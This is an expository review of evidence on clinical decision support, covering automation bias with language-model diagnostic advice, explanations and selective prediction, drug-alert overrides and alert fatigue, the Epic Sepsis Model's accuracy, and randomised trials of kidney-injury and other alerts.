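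Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% with the AI as a second opinion and 85% with the AI as a first opinion. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. Physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most directly affect a patient.

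This is some evidence against making doctors decide first, but the trial had no planted errors. The AI alone averaged 87%, well above the physicians' 75%. When software is that much better than its users, any design that makes them adopt more of its answers will look good, so the comparison does not show which order is safer when the software is wrong.

The second opinion may have done some harm. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI, but fell in 12, or 8% of the total. The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the rise may have come from taking a second look at the case.

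Everett and colleagues found a further problem specific to language models. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, but in only 3% when the AI did. The model had instructions to disregard the physician's diagnoses when forming its own, but apparently did not always do so. A doctor who asks for a second opinion in this way may get her own opinion back and take it as confirmation. A critique could have the same weakness. Designers could avoid this by having the model produce its own answer before it receives the doctor's.

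Deciding first may also make people too hard to persuade. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment outside medicine, people who had already judged whether two faces matched were sceptical of advice that contradicted them, even when it was right. Those who correctly changed their minds were no more confident than those who made errors. If doctors react the same way, having them decide first will prevent some over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

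### Confidence scores and traffic lights

Ideally, a warning would make doctors suspicious of only the wrong answers. Qazi's university, Lahore University of Management Sciences, has registered a trial of this idea with 72 physicians, titled *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Physicians using ChatGPT-5.1 see a figure for the model's general accuracy, meant to set realistic expectations, and a traffic-light colour for each case. The university registered the trial before recruitment, so the registration describes the design but has no results. Because physicians receive both cues together, the trial cannot show whether the colours or the accuracy figure produced any benefit.

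The usefulness of a traffic-light rating will depend largely on how many wrong answers get a green light. In the dermatology experiment, citations worked as an informal rating of this kind. When most physicians who rated a question thought that a citation supported the model's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But the published percentages imply that about 11 of the model's 24 wrong answers had an apparently supportive citation, and physicians found those errors hardest to resist.

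Studies of explicit confidence scores are few and small. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with a model that displayed its uncertainty, and they still agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but worsened them when the AI was highly certain. Showing high confidence in a wrong answer could easily do more harm than showing no confidence score.

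Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, but their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy. In the tumour cell experiment, the experts relied more on the AI when they felt surer of their assisted estimates. The AI's agreement may account for much of a doctor's confidence in her conclusion.

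### Explanations

An explanation can help a doctor check the AI's advice, but it can also persuade the doctor to accept advice that is wrong. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Three studies found that explanations made wrong advice more damaging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

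Written reasoning from a language model might be easier to check than a picture. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such reasoning with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group had no AI. The other groups received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

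| Form of advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Agreement with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

For the list, the last column shows agreement with the top item. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong.

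Radiologists agreed with a wrong answer more than twice as often when it headed a list, but this may not mean that the list format misled them more, because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in different formats. The top item on its list was right in 65% of cases, the single diagnosis in 75%, and the diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning in 80%. The list may have been wrong on cases where radiologists would have made the same mistake without AI, as the lung pathologists usually did.

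The step-by-step format may also have led partly because its output was more accurate. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the three formats were all right or all wrong, radiologists with the list did about as well as those with step-by-step reasoning (95.8% and 94.0%). In another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the step-by-step format kept its advantage. Reasoning that a radiologist can follow therefore probably helps, but by less than 12 points. There was no sign that the ranked list protected anyone from bad advice.

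Adding step-by-step reasoning did not help in every study. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased output markedly reduced the benefit, and adding reasoning did not restore it.

### Withholding doubtful advice

If explanations and warnings work unevenly, a designer might prefer to withhold bad advice. In *selective prediction*, the software shows its output only when it is likely to help, and otherwise leaves the decision to the clinician. Developers usually estimate the benefit by simulation, assuming that a clinician who sees no prediction will decide as she would have without AI.

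*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can each cause it, alone or together, and the AI scored each one from "unlikely" to "likely". Every clinician decided three cases without AI and then six with it. For one group, the software hid its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

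The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or was one of those few.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, when the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, when the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the AI's predictions undid the rise in unnecessary treatment but did not reduce missed treatment. When the AI was wrong about a patient who had a condition, its prediction was "unlikely". Clinicians who saw that prediction missed the treatment 41% of the time. Those who saw only that the model deferred to them missed it 42% of the time, as though they took the deferral to mean "unlikely".

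Jabbour and colleagues suggest two ways that a model's deferral may mislead clinicians. Clinicians may take deferral to mean that there is no diagnosis, or they may give more weight to the conditions that the display has brought to mind. Suppose that the woman with pneumonia also has swollen ankles, and the screen shows that heart failure is likely, that COPD is unlikely, and that the model defers to the doctor on pneumonia. With no estimate shown for pneumonia, the doctor may assume that software able to detect it would have flagged it. The doctor also now has heart failure as an explanation for the breathlessness, and a treatment to give.

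Misunderstanding of the message seems unlikely to fully explain the effect, because participants had to confirm before continuing that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it deferred. The effect seemed to depend on experience. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software in practice, and by 2 points among those who had. However, those with experience were also more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference between the two increases for significance.

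Whether withholding advice reduces harm depends on how much worse it is to miss a treatment than to give one needlessly. In 100 decisions where the condition is present and 100 where it is absent, the rates in the table give 71 errors without AI, 96 with wrong predictions and 83 with withheld ones, so withholding removes about half of the added errors. If a missed treatment does three times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the weighted totals are 133, 178 and 167, and withholding removes only about a quarter of the added harm. Jabbour and colleagues think missed treatment may well be the more harmful error in respiratory failure, where a delay in antibiotics can be dangerous.

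A real product would probably do worse. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a hospital's software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. It would show some wrong predictions and hide more correct ones.

An option list could mislead in the same way about the diagnoses it leaves out. Its designers could add serious conditions that the software has not assessed, though none of these experiments tested this.

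### What written cases leave out

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. The rest mostly used surveys or simulations, where a wrong answer has no consequences for the participant. Clinicians in the selective prediction study completed an anonymous survey of about 20 minutes for a $50 gift card. With a real patient, they might check the advice more carefully. They might also follow it more readily if they feared having to explain later why they overruled the software.

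Workload is just as hard to reproduce. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a pathology department comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a ten-second countdown. A written case also comes with the history taken and the tests done. A doctor on the ward has to decide what to ask, and wrong advice could stop her from collecting the fact that would have exposed it. But she can also go back to the patient, call a colleague or wait for another test result, which she can't do with a written case.

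The planted errors were also far more frequent than a hospital would probably tolerate. If each wrong recommendation lowers the score on that case by 28 points, as in the rough calculation from Qazi's trial, then software that is wrong in 5% of cases would lower the average score by only 1.4 points. But a doctor who has seen 50 good recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully than a participant who sees three bad ones in an hour.

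Experience could also teach doctors when to distrust the software. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether 105 physicians would learn this. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The labels did not predict who would benefit, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and learned the outcome immediately, which is much better feedback than most doctors get.

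Participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct figure for both was 50. This error may arise partly because physicians who follow the labels limit the evidence that could show the labels are wrong. A doctor who seldom prescribes ceftriaxone because the software ranks it low will see few patients recover on it, and will have little chance to learn that the ranking is wrong.

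## Records of alerts in hospital use: overrides and alert fatigue

Unlike written cases, hospital records can show how clinicians treat advice that has interrupted them many times a day for years. Drug alerts, most of which are critiques, are the oldest large-scale example of such advice.

Clinicians override most medication alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) also covered alerts about allergies, doses and kidney function, and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies.

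How worrying these rates are depends on how many of the overrides were mistakes.

### Sensible and mistaken overrides

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) covers 38,409 alerts at a large teaching hospital, all for interactions that the software classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Almost half of the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners. The software checked for interacting drugs over too long a period, so it could warn a doctor who was just switching a patient from one drug to the other.

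Reviewers elsewhere have been much harsher. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, they judged between 3.2% and over 90% of overrides inappropriate. The type of alert explains part of this range. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, at least 83% of overrides were appropriate when the alert concerned only allergies, compared with 0% to 84% when it concerned interactions. Some of the variation also comes from the reviewers rather than the doctors, because each research team wrote its own criteria.

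The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts do little to show whether the override was right. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. Their most common reason, in 33% of cases, was that they would monitor the patient. That is a good reason if the doctor then orders the blood test, but the alert record would look the same if she picked it because it was the quickest way to close the alert.

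Clinicians can be selective when an alert depends on facts about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had used such a painkiller before, but only about 4% of the rest. They seem to have used judgement rather than overriding alerts by reflex, although earlier use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for the patient.

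### Injuries after overrides

Poly and colleagues found five studies that compared *adverse drug events* (injuries from a medicine) after appropriate and inappropriate overrides. All five found more injuries after inappropriate ones. In one, which covered six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017, there were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The difference was largest for kidney alerts (30.8 against 0) and smallest for dose alerts (17.6 against 11.1).

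This is good evidence that some of the dismissed warnings mattered, but weaker evidence that the overrides caused the injuries. The reviewers were certain that the drug was responsible in only 4 of the 56 events, and many of the others were changes on a heart tracing that can precede a dangerous rhythm. Patients can also be harmed when a doctor is right to give a risky drug, and the rates imply that most of the 56 events followed appropriate overrides, because those were much more common.

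Serious consequences may also be rare compared with the number of alerts. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on the US government's patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes an earlier intensive care study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts. The researchers found seven adverse drug events, which were again more likely after mistaken overrides.

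A better test of whether alerts prevent harm is to compare patients whose clinicians receive them with patients whose clinicians do not. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight such studies, seven of them randomised, with 43,413 patients in total. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing. The odds of the adverse interactions that the alerts targeted were 14% lower with alerts, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 44% lower to 34% higher, so Holbrook and colleagues could not establish that the alerts made patients safer.

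### Overload and distrust

Researchers often blame alert fatigue for high override rates, but they seldom measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, and it did so only by counting alerts.

There are two main explanations for alert fatigue. The overload explanation is that doctors receive more warnings than they have time or attention to sort through. The distrust explanation is that doctors learn from false alarms that a warning is seldom worth reading. They can then start overriding alerts out of habit, including true ones, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes.

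The overload and distrust accounts predict different results if a hospital halves its alerts by removing true and false ones in equal proportion. Doctors should handle the remaining alerts better if overload is the problem, but not if distrust is, because each alert is as likely to be wrong as before. In practice, hospitals try to remove only the useless alerts. This leaves doctors with fewer alerts and makes a larger share of them correct, so any improvement fits both accounts.

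The best-known attempt to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, using records of about 1.3 million reminders (to vaccinate a patient, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts. They compared two possible causes, overload and *desensitisation*, in which people gradually stop noticing a familiar alert even if it is accurate.

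For reminders, the results supported overload more than desensitisation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, the pattern expected from desensitisation. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

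The finding on repeated reminders fits distrust at least as well as overload, since a repeated reminder rarely tells the clinician anything new. It also fits the simpler explanation that she had already considered the matter. If a clinician overrode a reminder the first time, the chance of an override on later occasions was 87.9%, compared with 51.9% if she had accepted it. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which overload alone doesn't easily explain. Ancker and colleagues suspect that differences between patients explain this, but such differences could also have influenced the other results.

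The drug alerts were much less informative because the typical clinician accepted almost none of them, so acceptance could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, but they accepted only 0.9%.

Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of public health messages, in which the odds that people remembered the content fell by 41% with each extra message per week. This supports overload. But in another study they cite, of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, responses fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. All of these processes probably occur, in proportions that vary with the alert.

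Staff who distrust alerts may not feel fatigued by them. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some hospital staff described less fatigue from unhelpful alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A hospital's survey of alert fatigue could therefore have its most reassuring results for alerts that staff no longer rely on.

### One true alert in eight

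Even fairly accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for an uncommon condition. In medical testing, *sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the test leaves alone. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *v* the share of patients who have the condition, then the share of alerts that are true is

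*s* × *v* / [*s* × *v* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *v*)].

If 70 of 1,000 hospital patients have sepsis, a score with 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity flags 23 of them and misses 47. It also flags 158 (17%) of the 930 patients without sepsis. Of the 181 alerts, 23 are true, or about one in eight.

Ancker and colleagues mention *probability matching*, the habit of responding to a signal about as often as it is correct. A doctor who did this and could not tell true alerts from false ones would respond to one alert in eight, and so to about 3 of the 23 true alerts.

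The sensitivity (33%) and specificity (83%) in this example come from a real product, the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic, which sells electronic medical records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases and detected 843. It also generated false alerts in 6,128 stays, so only 12% of its 6,971 alerts were true. These counts match the sensitivity and specificity in the example.

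Doctors also learned little from most of the true alerts. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one alert in 38.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, was imprecise. The choice of threshold also matters, although Patient Safety Solutions notes that the researchers used one within Epic's recommended range.

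Later work raised doubts about whether the alerts arrive early enough. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a median warning time of zero minutes at two emergency departments in Houston. An alert gives the doctor no extra time to act if the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis when it arrives.

### The revised sepsis model

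Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table converts their results and those of the 2021 study into approximate numbers per 1,000 visits or stays.

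| Version and health system | Sepsis cases | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan | 66 | 22 | 159 | 44 |
| Revised, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 163 | 16 |
| Revised, Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 112 | 26 |
| Revised, Emory (Atlanta) | 35 | 21 | 58 | 14 |
| Revised, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 18 | 11 | 39 | 7 |

The two Michigan rows are not directly comparable because the studies defined sepsis differently. The 2026 study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases. Running both versions of the model on the same patients gives a fairer comparison. When each version was set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the original model's alerts were true, compared with 13% to 26% of the revised model's.

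The revised model is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. This is hard to fix because few patients have sepsis. At MetroHealth, fewer than 2% did, so only about one alert in five was true even though the model's specificity was 96%.

These figures count each patient once, but a doctor may see several alerts about the same patient. When Wong, Currey and colleagues assessed every score separately, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which covered three Boston-area hospitals that had not adjusted the model to their own data. There were 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by prediction.

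As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. The 2026 studies measured the revised model's accuracy but did not test whether its alerts saved lives.

### Reducing the load

Hospitals have tried several ways to cut the number of alerts, but there is much more evidence about how these affect alerts than about how they affect patients. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes.

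The simplest remedy is to remove low-value alerts. When a children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to a study cited by Ancker and colleagues. The drop doesn't show that the pharmacists became more attentive or caught more errors, because arithmetic alone could explain it. Out of every 100 alerts, they had overridden 93 and accepted 7. If the hospital removed 50 of the 93 and the pharmacists treated the rest as before, they would accept 7 out of 50 and override 86%. They would still save the time they had spent on the 50 removed alerts.

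Tiering by severity means interrupting the doctor only for the most dangerous problems and showing the others without an interruption. Poly and colleagues recommend it, with hard stops for serious interactions. Tiering works only if the software rates severity correctly for the particular patient. The 88.2% override rate at the teaching hospital was for alerts in the "very severe" category, so a severe label did not make them relevant. Hard stops can also delay treatment that patients need, and researchers ended one randomised trial early for this reason.

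Passive displays show drug alerts without interrupting doctors. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* (2024) describes one at Heidelberg University Hospital, where doctors open a separate window to see alerts listed by severity. The system does not record whether anyone has viewed an alert or what they decided, so it produces no override rate. A hospital could eliminate recorded overrides by switching to a passive display without making anyone more likely to notice a dangerous order.

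Muting is another common approach, in which the software sends no further alerts about a patient for some hours after an alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that muting for eight hours would substantially reduce sepsis alerts, but most of those remaining would still be false. Tuttle and colleagues found a more serious problem when they measured how often the model would score a patient who was about to develop sepsis above one who was not. Muting reduced this figure from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and muting can then suppress a later, correct alert.

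Machine-learned filtering has had the most striking results. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes MedAware, a system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based software, and its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes.

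The last figure probably means eight times as many changes per alert, because an eightfold rise in total changes would require each alert to be about 800 times as effective as before. With one-hundredth as many alerts, eight times as many changes per alert would mean that total changes fell by about 92%. Many of the lost changes may have been pointless, and the new system can also catch errors that the old one missed. At two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. A hospital would still need to know how many harmful orders went through under each system before concluding that patients were safer with fewer alerts.

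### How attention fails

An override rate is a poor measure of attention. In an invented example, a doctor receives 80 alerts, of which 10 are true. When she is attentive, she acts on 8 of the true alerts and 7 of the false ones, so she overrides 81%. After a year of false alarms, she acts on 2 true alerts and 1 false one out of another 80, so she overrides 96%. Both rates are within the range that Poly and colleagues found in real hospitals, but she now misses 8 true alerts instead of 2. Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue instead by a sustained fall in appropriate responses, which requires someone to judge whether each response was appropriate.

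In the example, the doctor also follows bad advice less often, so her fatigue would look like an improvement in a study that measured only over-reliance. Her freedom to dismiss alerts protects patients from the software's mistakes, but the alerts protect patients from her own mistakes only while she still reads them. In one American case, a doctor and a pharmacist both dismissed overdose alerts, and a child received dozens of times the intended dose.

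If a doctor stops reading drug alerts, her own order goes through, but if she stops reading an order set with boxes ticked in advance, the software's choices go through. A ranked list is in between, because she still has to choose something. Alert records are therefore strong evidence that clinicians can stop paying attention to advice they are free to ignore, but they can't show whether a doctor tired of option lists would ignore them or take the top item.

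## Randomised trials with patients

Several randomised trials have tested whether patients do better when their clinicians receive advice. The advice ranged in force from a message giving a diagnosis to an alert that blocked an order. Each trial compared one form of advice with usual care, and none compared a list of options with a recommendation. We can therefore judge the effect of force only by comparing trials that had different patients and hospitals.

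### An alert that blocked the order

Patients taking warfarin to prevent blood clots are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some continued to do so. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a trial that they and their colleagues published in 2010. They randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all resident doctors, to either the usual phone calls or a pop-up that refused the order.

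The pop-up described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. It was nearly a hard stop, but clinicians could get around it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a reason they gave for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts. In the control group, the software silently recorded 148 occasions when it would have shown an alert, and 13.5% of these met the same criterion. The alert worked best in the first three months and then weakened steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

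Each month, the researchers also looked for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and found four in the alert group. One received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive. Two received warfarin late, one by one day and the other by three. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether denying the alert to the control group was ethical.

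The alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the four delays mean that about one in 13 waited for treatment or missed it. Such a case could count as a success under the ten-minute measure, since a clinician who gives up on a drug the patient needs has not reordered it. The researchers did not establish how many patients bled in either group, and Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that the harms may have outweighed the benefits.

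Much of the alert's effect probably came from the fact that the patient went without the second drug until the clinician took another step after the pop-up. When a pharmacist phoned instead, the clinician's order stayed in place unless she changed it.

### A kidney alert that only informed

Acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in kidney function, affects roughly 15% of hospital patients, and doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether telling clinicians about it would help. The trial randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For about half the patients, a pop-up appeared when a clinician opened the record. It reported the injury and linked to an order set of low-risk tests, but made no recommendation about the individual patient's treatment.

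Clinicians noticed the alert, but it changed care only slightly. The share of patients with kidney injury on their problem list rose from 63.0% to 70.0%, and the share with an order for an intravenous fluid drip within 24 hours rose from 34.8% to 38.4%. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had developed worse kidney injury, received dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% in the usual care group. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so any overall benefit was probably small.

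The results for deaths differed sharply between hospitals.

| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |

The difference at the teaching hospitals could easily be due to chance. At the non-teaching hospitals, the risk of death was 1.82 times as high with the alert (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72).

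### Did the alert cause deaths?

There are good reasons to take the extra deaths seriously. The death rate in the usual care group at the non-teaching hospitals matched the rate there two years before the trial, so it was not unusually low. The researchers adjusted for differences in patients' health at the start, which lowered the relative risk to 1.58, but it remained statistically significant. They had also added a test for differences between hospitals to their plan before the alerts began at either hospital where harm later appeared.

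But that planned test gave only borderline evidence that the alert's effect on deaths varied between the six hospitals (P = 0.05). Wilson and colleagues divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching after seeing the results. That comparison gave a P value of 0.001, but there are 31 ways to divide six hospitals into two groups, and the researchers could have looked at any of four outcomes. Multiplying 0.001 by 31 gives about 0.03, and multiplying again by four gives about 0.12. This correction is too strict, because teaching status is an obvious way to divide hospitals and the outcomes overlap, but the evidence is still weaker than a P value of 0.001 would normally indicate.

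It is also hard to see how the alert could have caused so many deaths. Across all six hospitals, it led to fluid drips for about 4 more patients in every 100, while deaths at the non-teaching hospitals rose by 7 in every 100. The researchers checked whether fluids, medicines, specialist consultations or the number of other alerts could account for the deaths, and none did. They speculate that the alert distracted doctors from more important care or pushed them to act unnecessarily, and that larger teaching hospitals had better safeguards.

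Wilson and colleagues call the finding a hypothesis for further research, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect". The evidence supports the first, more cautious statement. They planned to check the non-teaching hospitals again in their next trial, but the ethics board refused to allow this, even though early results from the teaching hospitals showed no harm. So nobody knows whether the extra deaths would recur.

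### More specific advice about kidney injury

The next trial tested a pop-up alert that named drugs that might be contributing to the patient's kidney injury. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury at the four teaching hospitals. All were taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a blood pressure drug of a type that affects the kidneys, or a proton pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid. The alert listed the patient's drugs of these types, prompted clinicians to consider whether there was a reason for them, and linked to the screen for stopping them. The ethics board limited how strongly the alert could recommend stopping a drug.

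A third trial used human advisers. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) describes how a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed patients' records and wrote personal recommendations within an hour of the kidney injury being detected. They did this for all 4,003 patients before the researchers randomised which patients' recommendations would be delivered. The researchers could therefore measure how much of the advice clinicians carried out without receiving it.

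| Advice | Change in care, advice v usual care | Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death, advice v usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury is present (2021) | Injury on problem list: 70.0% v 63.0% | 21.3% v 20.9% |
| Reconsider these drugs (2023) | A listed drug stopped within 24 hours: 61.1% v 55.9% | 23.1% v 25.3% |
| Personal recommendations (2024) | Recommendations carried out within 24 hours: 33.8% v 24.3% | 19.8% v 18.4% |

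None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. The 2023 alert has the most promising result, with a relative risk of 0.92 (0.83 to 1.01). At the same four hospitals, the informational alert had a relative risk of 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07). These ranges overlap so much that they give little reason to think naming the drugs helped.

Patients taking proton pump inhibitors did seem to benefit from the 2023 alert, with 27% having a bad outcome, compared with 31% under usual care. But Wilson and colleagues estimated that only about a tenth of this effect came from stopping the drug. The alert may have led to other improvements in care, or the result may be due to chance.

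The personal recommendations were the most specific advice, and they also failed to improve outcomes. The advisers wrote an average of 3.6 recommendations per patient. Delivering them raised the share carried out by 9.5 percentage points, or only about one extra action for every three patients.

Wilson (2025), in *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients*, a talk on all three trials, lists four situations in which an alert cannot work. The clinician may already know about the problem, not care about it, have no specific action to take, or take an action that makes no difference to the patient. Wilson sees the last two as the main barriers for kidney injury. If so, we can learn little from these trials about how to word advice for a condition with an effective treatment, because an option list and a recommendation will do equally little if none of the treatments in them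 works.

### A warning that reduced deaths

An AI warning that names no treatment can save lives. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients under the care of 39 physicians. An AI analysed each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the intervention group, the patient's physician received the AI's report and a warning if the patient appeared to be at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients.

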